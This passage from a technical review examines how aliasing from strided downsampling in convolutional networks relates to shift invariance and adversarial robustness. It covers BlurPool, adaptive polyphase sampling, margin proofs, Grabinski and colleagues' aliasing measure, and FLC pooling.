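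Vasconcelos and colleagues also place the filter differently from Zhang. Zhang's BlurPool comes after the ReLU, so it also weakens the high frequencies that the ReLU has just created. Because those frequencies cause no aliasing until the next stride, Vasconcelos and colleagues filter between the convolution and its stride and leave the ReLU's output unblurred. On ImageNet-C, their network's mean corruption error was 70.0, against 73.4 for BlurPool and 76.7 for a published ResNet-50. Part of the gap to the published network may come from the training recipe, because their own unfiltered network was already slightly more accurate than the published one.

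Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered images, did not have the same effect as the filters. In longer training runs, ResNet-50 reached 77.36% without augmentation or filters, 77.32% with augmentation, 77.76% with filters and 78.45% with both. Vasconcelos and colleagues then removed one sixteenth of the frequency spectrum at a time from the test images. The filtered network beat the plain one whichever band was missing, while the augmented network did so only when the lowest frequencies were missing. The gain from filters alone had shrunk from about one point in the shorter runs to 0.4, so longer training may provide some of the same benefit as the filters.

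These results cover accuracy and random corruption. An attacker would be most interested in the skip connection, because it does not blur high frequencies before the stride, whatever the main path has learned.

### Two experiments on what networks learn by themselves

Ribeiro and Schön used an artificial task to test whether networks can cope with aliasing without filtering it out. They made 32-by-32 images by multiplying a cosine wave along the rows by another along the columns, each with a random phase, and then adding random noise. Networks had to identify the pair of frequencies from 400 possible pairs, so a network would do badly if its strides made those frequencies impossible to tell apart. The ResNets halved their feature maps twice but still beat fully connected networks, which never downsample. When the noise was stronger, adding channels improved the ResNets, while adding layers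 did not help and sometimes hurt. This fits the idea that several channels, each aliased differently, can together preserve information that any single channel loses.

In their second experiment, Ribeiro and Schön examined a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. For each entry in the spectrum after a stride, they checked which of the four entries folded into it exceeded a tenth of the largest entry in the downsampled spectrum. They called the entry non-aliased if only the one that belongs at that frequency did, aliased if only one from another frequency did, and "aliased-tangled" if several did. Tangled aliasing is harder to undo. They repeated this for every channel at seven downsampling points, including skip connections.

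About half of all entries were aliased, most of them tangled, and the share was highest in the deepest layers. The network could have learned anti-aliasing filters in its main path but had not learned enough of them to prevent this. By the same count, more than half of the entries were aliased in a 20-layer ResNet for the wave task, although that network identified the frequencies with 99.2% accuracy.

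Aliasing also seemed unrelated to mistakes, since its share was almost identical for images that ResNet-34 classified correctly and those it misclassified. Under PGD with 100 steps, the share rose only a little as the attack budget grew and accuracy collapsed. Ribeiro and Schön concluded that aliasing did not look like the main weakness that the attack exploits.

Their count is a crude measure for that question, though, because it registers whether high frequencies contribute but not in which direction. In the eight-sample example, an attacker who reversed the sign of the fast wave would cut the output's amplitude from 1.5 to 0.5, but the result would count as tangled in both cases, so the share of aliased entries would not change. Comparing images in one trained network also cannot show how the network would have turned out if it had never aliased, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect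 that much of the harm occurs during training, when aliasing corrupts features that the network might have learned to use. The experiments do establish that heavy aliasing is normal in an accurate classifier.

### Choosing the grid instead of filtering

Azulay and Weiss had shown that no blur before a stride can guarantee shift invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found an exact solution that uses no filter. A stride of 2 always keeps the even positions of a row, but the odd positions would make an equally valid smaller row. When the input moves by one position, these two candidates swap places. Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), computes both and keeps the one with the larger norm (the square root of the sum of squares). An image has four candidates, and all channels of a layer use the same one.

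In the eight-sample row from the first section, the even positions hold 1.5, 0, −1.5, 0, with norm 2.12, and the odd positions hold 0.35, −0.35, −0.35, 0.35, with norm 0.71. APS keeps the even positions because their norm is larger. If the row moves by one position, the values 1.5, 0, −1.5, 0 land on the odd positions, and APS keeps those instead. The output is the same up to a shift, and this remains true after a ReLU and every later layer of this kind, so the average that global pooling takes at the end does not change.

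The amplitude is now 1.5 wherever the row lies, but the true slow wave has amplitude 1, so APS has made the error constant but not smaller. Chaman and Dokmanić state that their output contains aliased components whenever the input has high frequencies, and conclude that anti-aliasing is not strictly necessary for shift invariance.

The selection rule in fact depends on aliasing. Call the even row $y_0$ and the odd row $y_1$. By the folding formula, the entries of their transforms have magnitudes $|X[k]+X[k+N/2]|/2$ and $|X[k]-X[k+N/2]|/2$. Squaring, subtracting and summing gives

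$$\|y_0\|^2-\|y_1\|^2=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N/2-1}\mathrm{Re}\Bigl(X[k]\,\overline{X[k+N/2]}\Bigr).$$

Each term pairs a frequency with the one that folds onto it. The larger norm belongs to the grid on which the folded waves, taken together, reinforce the true ones. In the example, the sum is 16, which gives a difference of 4, matching the squared norms of 4.5 and 0.5. An ideal low-pass filter would make every term zero, so the norms would be equal and APS could not use them to choose a grid. A similar effect appears in the ImageNet results. Among 50,000 images, the number with equal norms was 0 without a blur, 2 with a 3-by-3 blur before APS, and 10 with a 5-by-5 blur.

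Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted training images. They used circular padding, in which a filter that reaches past one edge of the map continues at the opposite edge, and measured consistency under circular shifts of up to 32 pixels:

| Downsampling | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare stride | 80.39 | 64.88 |
| 5-by-5 blur | 87.88 | 66.85 |
| APS | 100 | 67.05 |
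| APS after a 5-by-5 blur | 99.98 | 67.52 |

APS was perfectly consistent even before training. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images, which the networks had never seen, APS stayed at 100% consistency, while a ResNet-18 with blurring dropped from 98.19% to 89.21%. The guarantee holds only when images wrap around at their edges. With ordinary zero padding and random crops, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 was 95.12% with APS alone, 95.13% with a 5-by-5 blur alone, and 96.25% with both.

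Later work extended APS. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that the output of APS shifts by an amount that depends on which grid it picked, which matters for tasks that need positions, such as segmentation. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) lets training decide how to pick the grid. It argues that invariance alone is worth little, since a network that always outputs zero is also invariant.

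Chaman and Dokmanić compared their networks without testing them against attacks on pixel values. APS may even create a new vulnerability. When two candidates have nearly equal norms, a tiny change to the input can switch which one APS selects, replacing the whole downsampled map.

### Why invariance can shrink the margin

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) start from a data set of two images, one with a single white dot on grey and the other with a single black dot on grey. With grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, each image is a list of $d$ pixel values, all zero except one.

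A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a weight vector of length 1, and compares it with a threshold. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other. If the dot is always at the same pixel, the classifier can put all its weight there, which gives scores of 1 and −1 and a margin of 2.

Now require the classifier to give the right answer wherever the dot is. Take the average score of an image $x$ over all $d$ circular shifts. The shifted copies add up to a constant image in which every pixel equals $\sum_i x_i$, so the average score is

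$$\frac1d\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr).$$

Across shifts, the lowest score of the white-dot image is at most its average score, and the highest score of the black-dot image is at least its average score. The pixels of the two images sum to 1 and −1, respectively, so the margin is at most $\tfrac{2}{d}\sum_i w_i$. The weights of a unit-length vector sum to at most $\sqrt d$, with equality only when every weight is $1/\sqrt d$. The margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier is therefore at most $2/\sqrt d$. Equal weights attain this bound because they give every shifted copy of an image the same score.

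Such a classifier can use only the average brightness of the image. An attacker can subtract $1/d$ from every pixel of the white-dot image, which brings the sum to zero and the image to the decision boundary. This change has an $L_2$ norm of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel moves by 0.0013 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the classifier could use a single pixel, the attacker would need a change of norm 1.

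Neural networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues prove that some of them behave linearly here. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how an extremely wide network generalises from its training examples. For a two-layer fully connected network that has learned an image $x$ as one class and $-x$ as the other, the decision on a new image $z$ depends on the sign of $z\cdot x$, and the margin does not shrink with image size. A convolutional network that ends in global average pooling compares every patch of $z$ with every patch of $x$ and averages the results. With patches of $q$ pixels, the difference between the kernel values for the two classes is

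$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Bigl(\sum_i z_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr),$$

so only the brightness of $z$ matters, just as in the linear case. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved as the theory predicts. Attacks on the fully connected network needed a change of norm close to 1, and attacks on the convolutional network needed about $1/\sqrt d$.

Aliasing plays no part in this example. The convolution has stride 1, so no frequencies fold. The harmful change is a uniform darkening, which has zero frequency, so a low-pass filter would leave it unchanged.

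### From dots to real images

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks and shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust to PGD, especially at large perturbation budgets. The most controlled comparison varied the circular padding in a network with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels. Without padding, each filter fits an MNIST image in only one position, so the network is fully connected. More padding lets each filter be applied at more positions. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, shift consistency rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD fell.

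The evidence from larger networks is less conclusive. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least shift-consistent of the convolutional networks and the most robust. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no built-in shift invariance, were more robust than ResNets with the same pre-training. Two of the transformers had shift consistencies of 83.5% and 78.1%, compared with 87.2% and 88.3% for the ResNets. But these networks differ in much more than shift invariance, and AlexNet is also far less accurate. The attack was PGD with ten steps and one random start, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

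Singla and colleagues also report a case in which a convolutional network was more robust than a fully connected one. They built classes from vectors with 2,000 values and measured the average $L_2$ change that an attack needed. When each class held 50 random, mutually orthogonal vectors, the fully connected network needed a change of 0.113 and the convolutional network 0.033. When the classes consisted of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, the convolutional network needed 0.272 and the fully connected network 0.129. Shifting a random vector produces many new directions that the classifier must also classify correctly, whereas a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency.

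Higher dimension alone did not seem to reduce robustness. In a third data set, every vector in a class shared a common component, which kept the two classes apart however many vectors there were. With a strong enough common component, the fully connected network was about equally robust for 50, 100 and 200 vectors per class. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies of one class come close to those of another, which depends on the data.

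### A wider trade-off between moving and changing pixels

Earlier work had found similar conflicts for rotations as well as shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes a task in which one strong feature reveals the class and many faint ones each add a little. An adversary who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, hiding it among the faint ones. A classifier that resists shifts does best to ignore those positions and rely on the remaining faint features, which small $L_\infty$ changes can overwhelm. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the small changes but not the shifts. For this task, the paper proves that robustness to one kind of change nearly excludes robustness to the other.

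In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) prove a similar quantitative trade-off in another simple statistical setting. The supplement constructs the data from a cyclic code, a set of words in which every circular shift of a member is also a member. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most $4/\sqrt d$, so the harmful change becomes fainter as inputs grow, as it does with the dots. Kamath and colleagues also tested ordinary convolutional networks and networks whose architecture handles rotations. Singla and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that adversarial robustness fell when data augmentation made these networks more invariant to rotation.

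None of these proofs involves downsampling, so they neither support nor refute the claim that attacks exploit aliasing, but they complicate experiments that could test it. Blurring before a stride removes some of the false low frequencies that an attacker might use, but it also makes the network more shift-invariant, which might help the attacker on some data. If adding a blur barely changes robust accuracy, the two effects may have cancelled. Networks with APS would help separate them because they are fully shift-invariant but still alias. Attacking the same ResNet with a plain stride, with APS, and with a blur followed by APS would vary one property at a time.

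## 2021 to 2022: measuring aliasing in robust and non-robust networks

Security researchers had already shown in a simpler setting that an attacker can exploit coarse sampling. A network usually takes images of one size, so ordinary software shrinks larger photographs first. Many resizing algorithms compute the small image from a few of the original pixels and ignore the rest. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter those few pixels so that a person sees a harmless picture at full size while the network receives a completely different one. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, reported that the default settings of some common vision and machine learning software were still vulnerable.

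Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) stress in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that these image-scaling attacks do not depend on the learning algorithm. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacks would succeed even if networks resisted every adversarial example, because the network receives a clean image of the wrong thing. They work because resizing algorithms do not use all pixels equally. Quiring and colleagues claim that their defence stops every variant, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most such defences ineffective when the attacker targets the resizing step and the classifier together.

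Exploiting a stride inside a network is harder than exploiting image scaling, because learned filters come before the stride and the perturbation budget limits the change to every pixel. Image-scaling attacks therefore do not establish whether FGSM or PGD exploits aliasing.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) tested whether networks that resist attacks also alias less, first in a five-page workshop paper, *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*. They extended the work in a journal article, *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (2022), and Grabinski revised it again for a chapter of her dissertation, *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (2025).

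### How the aliasing measure works

The measure compares the feature map that a strided convolution produces with a version of the same map that has no aliasing. For an input map of $2N$ by $2N$ values, it takes five steps:

1. Apply the layer's learned filters with stride 2, as the network does. The result has $N$ by $N$ values.
2. Apply the same filters to the same input with stride 1. The result has $2N$ by $2N$ values.
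3. Take the Fourier transform of both results, and divide each by the number of values in its map, so that a given wave has the same strength in both spectra.
4. Crop the larger spectrum to its $N$ lowest frequencies in each direction. These lie in its four corners, because the indices above the midpoint mirror those below it, and the corners join to form an $N$ by $N$ spectrum.
5. Subtract one small spectrum from the other, add up the absolute differences, and average the totals over all channels.

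If $F^{\text{crop}}_k$ and $F^{\text{stride}}_k$ are the two small spectra for channel $k$, and there are $K$ channels, the aliasing measure is

$$AM=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|F^{\text{crop}}_k-F^{\text{stride}}_k\bigr\|_1.$$

The division in step 3 turns the mean in the folding formula into a sum, so each entry of the strided spectrum is the sum of the four entries that fold onto it. The crop keeps only the entry that belongs at that frequency, so the difference between the two spectra is the sum of the other three. The measure adds up the size of this false content over all frequencies. Because the comparison comes after the learned filters, a network that has learned to blur before its stride gets a low value.

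In the eight-sample example from the first section, the slow wave had amplitude 1 and the fast wave amplitude 0.5. The cropped spectrum has two entries of 0.5 for the slow wave, and the strided spectrum has 0.75 in both places. The absolute differences add up to 0.5, the amplitude of the fast wave. If the fast wave has the opposite sign, the strided entries are 0.25 and the measure is still 0.5. Like Ribeiro and Schön's count of aliased entries, the measure reflects how much has folded but not whether the folded wave strengthens or cancels the true one.

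### The measure depends on scale

Doubling every value in the example doubles the measure, although the fast wave is still half as strong as the slow one. This is a problem for comparing networks, because the size of a network's internal values is partly arbitrary. If two convolutions have a ReLU between them, halving the weights and biases of the first and doubling the weights of the second leaves every prediction unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But if the first convolution has a stride, its measured aliasing falls by half. A network could therefore get a lower value merely because its activations are smaller.

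Ribeiro and Schön's count does not depend on scale, since it compares each entry with the largest one in the same spectrum. Dividing the aliasing measure by the total of the cropped spectrum would also remove the effect of scale, giving a ratio of 0.5 in the example. Grabinski and colleagues report only the undivided sum.

The sum also depends on the size of the map. Grabinski found much more aliasing at the first downsampling step of WideResNet-28-10 than at the second, and attributes this to map size. For noise-like content of a fixed strength, a map with twice the side length gives about twice the sum. Comparisons between layers therefore mean little. Comparing networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but not the problem with scale.

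Grabinski also notes a flaw in the alias-free version. Cutting off a spectrum sharply can introduce ripples, so the measure may favour feature maps with such ripples.

### Robust networks alias less than standard ones

For the comparison, Grabinski and colleagues took adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of two architectures from RobustBench, a public collection of models with their accuracies under AutoAttack. WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, halves the resolution of its feature maps twice. Each halving uses one strided convolution in the main path and one in the skip connection, so there are four places to measure aliasing. PreActResNet-18 is smaller and halves the resolution three times, which gives six places.

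The standard networks for comparison had no adversarial training. For WideResNet-28-10, one came from RobustBench, and Grabinski and colleagues trained another themselves for 200 epochs. Both had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. At all four places, the adversarially trained networks showed much less aliasing than these two. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was strongly negative between aliasing and robust accuracy:

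| Place in WideResNet-28-10 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| First halving, main path | −0.87 |
| First halving, skip connection | −0.97 |
| Second halving, main path | −0.77 |
| Second halving, skip connection | −0.91 |

Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarial training encourages networks to learn to downsample properly. This does not fit the skip connections well, even though the correlation is strongest there, because their filters are usually one pixel wide and so cannot blur. If aliasing is lower there, the skip connections must be receiving smoother feature maps, combining channels so that their fine detail cancels, or producing smaller values overall. In the first case the improvement happened in earlier layers, and in the last it may be only a change of scale.

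On PreActResNet-18, most of the adversarially trained networks again had less aliasing than the standard one. The difference was in the second and third layers (groups of convolutions between downsampling steps) and was not significant in the fourth. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that deep feature maps encode meaning sparsely and may be harder to affect through aliasing, but leave this for further work.

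### Among robust networks alone

The correlations for WideResNet-28-10 include the two standard networks. When one group of networks has no robustness and high aliasing, and another has good robustness and low aliasing, the correlation will be strong even if the two quantities are unrelated within each group. Results for the two standard networks suggest they may be unrelated within that group, since the one from RobustBench aliased less than the other but neither had any robust accuracy.

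The PreActResNet-18 networks that Grabinski and colleagues trained themselves allow a better check. They followed the published recipes of Wong and colleagues and of Rice and colleagues (2020), and measured aliasing in the second layer as the average over the main path and the skip connection. "Free" training reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by using each gradient to update both the attack and the weights.

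| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.29 | 0.00 | 12.12 |
| FGSM, full length | 90.85 | 7.05 | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped early using PGD | 80.16 | 39.76 | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped early using aliasing | 82.91 | 52.43 | 5.78 |
| Free | 83.86 | 48.10 | 5.62 |
| Recipe of Rice and colleagues | 84.58 | 46.70 | 3.99 |
| PGD | 85.06 | 56.37 | 6.30 |

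The correlation between aliasing and PGD accuracy is −0.90 over all seven networks. Excluding the standard network and the FGSM network that collapsed, it is +0.19 over the other five. Of these five, the PGD-trained network is the most robust but has the most aliasing, and the network with the least aliasing is fourth in robustness. Five networks are too few to establish any relation, but the table shows no sign that less aliasing makes a fairly robust network more robust.

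Clean accuracy also correlates with aliasing across the seven networks in this table (+0.86). The two least robust networks have the highest clean accuracy and the most aliasing, so we can't tell from these seven networks whether aliasing is linked to robustness itself or to other properties that adversarial training changes, such as clean accuracy.

None of the networks has an aliasing measure near zero. Grabinski and colleagues write that any value above zero should, in theory, make a network easy to attack, but the PGD-trained network, at 6.30, still classifies 56% of images correctly under attack. If aliasing does make networks vulnerable, the effect must depend on the amount of aliasing and how later layers process it.

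### Which frequencies the attacks change

Grabinski and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the standard networks and on three robust ones of each architecture, subtracted the original images from the attacked ones, and took the Fourier transform of the differences in each color channel. Attacks on robust networks mostly changed the low frequencies, which carry an image's coarse structure, while attacks on non-robust networks could change low, middle or high frequencies.

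The proposed explanation is that attacks use aliasing to flip a network's decision with high-frequency changes. If a network aliases less, the attacker would have to change the coarse structure of the input instead. The spectra are consistent with this explanation, but also with any other process that makes robust networks less sensitive to fine detail.

A ReLU can also turn high frequencies into low ones, without any downsampling. Take a feature map that is close to zero, with a ripple on top that alternates between $+a$ and $-a$. Its average is zero. After a ReLU, the ripple alternates between $a$ and 0, so its average is $a/2$ and the fine pattern has produced a uniform shift. An attack with strong high frequencies therefore need not depend on a stride.

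Grabinski and colleagues took the same spectra for a network during FGSM training, just before and just after its robustness collapsed. Before the collapse, the spectra resembled those of the RobustBench networks. Afterwards, the changes moved to frequencies higher than the middle frequencies typical of attacks on the standard network, even though the standard network in the table aliases more than the collapsed one. Aliasing alone therefore does not predict which frequencies an attack changes most, and the spectra also vary with the data set and the architecture.

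### A network without strides

A fully connected network has no feature maps to downsample, so the aliasing measure does not apply to it. Grabinski and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network with about 40,000 weights on MNIST and compared it with a convolutional network of similar size. The fully connected network reached 97.68% clean accuracy, but both networks had 0% robust accuracy.

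The attacks on the convolutional network produced fine artefacts spread over the whole image, while those on the fully connected network formed blocks centred on the digit. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels*, attribute the bias towards high-frequency attacks to translational symmetry (the same filter applies at every position) and small filters, neither of which requires downsampling. A convolutional network without stride would have both properties, so comparing it with a strided one and a fully connected one would show how much of the fine texture comes from downsampling.

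Grabinski and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget under AutoAttack. The convolutional network was more robust at budgets up to about 0.07, and the fully connected network was more robust above that. Beyond 0.1, the attack fooled both almost completely. The fully connected network's advantage at larger budgets agrees with the MNIST results of Singla and colleagues, who attributed theirs to shift invariance. The comparison therefore does not clearly show how much aliasing adds to adversarial vulnerability.

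### Aliasing when FGSM training collapses

The closest link between aliasing and robustness appears within single training runs. After each epoch, Grabinski and colleagues measured aliasing on 100 random CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarially trained networks showed less aliasing than the standard one throughout, except that aliasing rose steeply near the end of the full-length FGSM run. In two other runs, they also recorded accuracy under PGD. It fell to zero as aliasing jumped, after 60 to 70 epochs for WideResNet-28-10 and about 180 for PreActResNet-18. Aliasing then remained high in both networks.

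Grabinski and colleagues call this collapse "robust overfitting", but Grabinski later calls it "catastrophic overfitting" in her dissertation. The later term is better because "robust overfitting" usually means a slower loss of robust accuracy on test images late in multi-step adversarial training.

Clean accuracy in WideResNet-28-10 was highest just before the collapse and stayed lower afterwards, while in PreActResNet-18 it rose just after. Both networks became much more confident, assigning higher probabilities to their predictions on clean and attacked images. Their confidence in wrong predictions under PGD was fairly low before the collapse and highest after it.

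Grabinski and colleagues took one reading per epoch, and aliasing and accuracy changed at about the same time, so the curves do not show which changed first. The jump in confidence is also a reason to suspect the scale problem. Higher confidence comes from larger differences between a network's outputs, and if its internal values also grew, the aliasing measure would rise even if the folded share of each map stayed the same. Other causes proposed for the collapse, such as the weight drift that Pan describes, could also explain the rise in aliasing.

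### Stopping before the collapse

The usual way to save an FGSM run is to test the network with PGD after each epoch and stop when the robust accuracy drops. Grabinski and colleagues replaced the PGD test with the aliasing measure. Their rule uses the second layer, where the jump was largest, and averages the main path and the skip connection. The value also depends on the images, since smooth pictures give less aliasing than textured ones. To allow for this, the rule compares each new value $AM_e$ with the median of the recorded ones and stops training at the first epoch $e$ for which

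$$AM_e>1.33\cdot\mathrm{median}(AM_1,\dots,AM_e).$$

Training then returns the weights from the last epoch that passed.

Grabinski and colleagues chose the 33% threshold by comparing the rule with the PGD test on five FGSM runs. Every threshold from 30% to 35% gave the same stopping point as PGD in all five. These runs are not an independent test of the threshold, because Grabinski and colleagues also used them to set it. They do not guarantee that 33% works for other architectures or data sets. They add that rules based on PGD accuracy also need a threshold.

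Measuring aliasing took about 0.90 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.32 seconds for the PGD test. Stopping training with the aliasing rule gave 52.43% accuracy under PGD, while stopping with the PGD test gave 39.76%. This gap of almost 13 points probably comes from differences between training runs or stopping settings rather than from the rule, since the two methods picked the same epoch in all five calibration runs. Full PGD training was still better, with 56.37% accuracy under PGD and higher clean accuracy. Grabinski adds that stopping early by any method may keep a network from reaching its best performance.

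The rule could be useful even if aliasing accompanies the collapse without causing it. The rule's success shows that the rise in aliasing is large and regular enough to detect in this setting.

### Could adversarial training lower aliasing as a side effect?

Adversarial training penalises a network for responding to small pixel changes. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on fine detail. Natural images have little energy in the high frequencies, so the network loses little by suppressing them, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation budget there. A network that does this produces smoother feature maps, so less high-frequency content aliases at each strided layer. Both robustness and low aliasing would then result from the smoother features, and removing the aliasing alone might bring little robustness.

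If attacks instead exploit aliasing, among other weaknesses, adversarial training would have to reduce it, and the same correlation would appear. Grabinski and colleagues favour this explanation and hypothesize that aliasing is one of the main factors behind the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes only the downsampling, since neither comparisons of trained networks nor the spectra of attacks on them can do so.

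Grabinski and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment on MNIST. They trained networks that differed only in whether they downsampled by strided convolution, max pooling or average pooling. Without adversarial training, all of them had 0% robust accuracy, although max pooling aliased more than three times as much as either of the others. With FGSM training at a budget of 0.3, max pooling had the most aliasing and the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, which seemed to support the hypothesis. Grabinski later repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and these are the results after FGSM training:

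| Downsampling | Robust accuracy, one run (%) | Aliasing, one run | Robust accuracy, three runs (%) | Aliasing, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 83.27 | 5.21 | 54.97 ± 38.98 | 9.15 ± 5.42 |
| Max pooling | 37.69 | 12.06 | 25.05 ± 10.21 | 11.49 ± 0.98 |
| Average pooling | 78.45 | 4.36 | 55.86 ± 35.55 | 16.75 ± 2.11 |

Average pooling had the least aliasing in the single runs but the most over three seeds, where its mean robust accuracy was still slightly higher than that of strided convolution. The standard deviations of 36 and 39 points are far larger than this difference, and Grabinski takes them as a sign that some networks suffered catastrophic overfitting. Max pooling remained the least robust, although it now aliased less than average pooling. All three layers alias to some degree, so the experiment lacks a network without aliasing. FLC pooling later made this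 possible by using the crop from step 4 of the measure as the downsampling layer.

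## 2022: pooling by cutting frequencies

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, by Grabinski and colleagues, introduced an alias-free layer called FLC pooling. They had seen aliasing increase sharply when FGSM training collapsed, and expected a network that samples without aliasing to do better under such training. Despite its name, the layer keeps the low frequencies and discards the high ones.

### The algorithm

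FLC pooling treats each channel separately. For a feature map of $N$ by $N$ values, it takes five steps:

1. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the map and divide it by the number of values.
2. Shift the spectrum so that frequency zero, which the transform puts in a corner, lies in the centre.
3. Keep only the rows and columns from $N/4$ up to, but not including, $3N/4$. These $N/2$ by $N/2$ entries are the central quarter of the spectrum.
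4. Undo the shift, so that frequency zero returns to the corner.
5. Take the inverse transform and keep the real part.

In the code that Grabinski and colleagues published, this takes two lines. The layer has no weights to train and no settings to choose.

In the eight-sample example from the first section, a slow wave of amplitude 1 carried a fast wave of amplitude 0.5. After steps 1 and 2, the spectrum looks like this, with index 7 now labelled −1, index 6 labelled −2, and so on:

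| Frequency | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The crop keeps frequencies −2 to 1, whose entries are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both entries of the fast wave lie outside it. The inverse transform on four samples gives

$$y[m]=0.5\,e^{2\pi i m/4}+0.5\,e^{-2\pi i m/4}=\cos(2\pi m/4),$$

which is 1, 0, −1, 0. The amplitude is exactly 1, where a bare stride gave 1.5 and Zhang's three-weight blur gave 0.93.

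The paper's formulas divide by the number of values in both the forward and inverse transforms, which would shrink the wave in this example to a quarter of its amplitude. The code divides only in the forward transform, so anyone who reimplements the layer should follow the code.

The crop is also slightly asymmetric, because it keeps frequency −2 but drops +2. Both entries belong to the wave with two cycles across the eight samples, $\cos(2\pi\cdot 2n/8+\varphi)$. After the crop, the output alternates between $\tfrac12\cos\varphi$ and $-\tfrac12\cos\varphi$, so a wave that starts on its crest passes at half strength and one that starts a quarter of a cycle later vanishes. Bare stride depends on $\varphi$ in the same way, but at twice the amplitude. This wave is at the new Nyquist frequency, which the sampling theorem excludes. The layer therefore removes every frequency above Nyquist, but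 its output at the Nyquist frequency itself still depends on phase.

In the PreActResNet-18 code, FLC pooling halves the map before the 3-by-3 convolution, which then runs at stride 1. The skip connection also pools first, then applies its one-pixel filter. This order avoids the full-resolution convolution that BlurPool needs, and it prevents aliasing in the skip connection, whose one-pixel filter could not have blurred the map. But it also widens the convolution's view, because three neighbouring values on the smaller map span about twice as much of the image as three on the larger one. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that moving a blur and its stride ahead of the convolution lowered clean accuracy, so the wider view is not clearly an advantage. A network with FLC pooling therefore differs from a strided one in both its aliasing and how much of the image its filters cover. The ReLUs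 can still cause aliasing within the smaller map, a problem that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba took up later in 2022.

### Earlier layers that crop the spectrum

Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015), in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already described the same steps under the name spectral pooling. They wanted to preserve more of the signal than max pooling does. Natural images have most of their power in the low frequencies, so discarding the high ones changes the image little. The crop can also have any size, so a network can shrink its maps gradually instead of halving them.

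Zhang (2021), in *Frequency Pooling*, analysed the operation mathematically. (This is Zhendong Zhang, not the Zhang who proposed BlurPool.) He proves that among all alias-free ways of downsampling, cropping the spectrum loses the least. To compare the small map with the original $x$, he enlarges it again by padding its spectrum with zeros. The enlarged map $\tilde x$ contains only low frequencies, which are orthogonal to the high-frequency part of $x$, so the squared error splits in two:

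$$\|\tilde x-x\|^2=\|\tilde x-x_{\text{low}}\|^2+\|x_{\text{high}}\|^2.$$

No alias-free method can reduce the last term, and cropping makes the other one zero.

His second result is that cropping the spectrum before or after shifting a signal gives the same output, because a shift by $t$ positions only multiplies entry $k$ of the spectrum by $e^{-2\pi i k t/N}$. In the eight-sample example, shifting the input by one position changes the output from 1, 0, −1, 0 to 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71. These are samples of the same wave, still with amplitude 1, shifted by half an output position. The proof requires setting the lopsided Nyquist entry to zero, which Zhang did not do in his networks because it discards information.

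The guarantee covers one such layer and not a stack of them. After the first layer, a one-pixel shift has become a shift of half a pixel, which a ReLU generally does not preserve, the same objection that Azulay and Weiss had made to blurring. In practice, the stacked layers still helped. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes, trained without shifted images, Zhendong Zhang reports these averages over three runs:

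| Downsampling | Accuracy (%) | Shift consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.60 | 45.00 |
| BlurPool | 74.49 | 58.24 |
| Frequency pooling | 73.93 | 57.48 |

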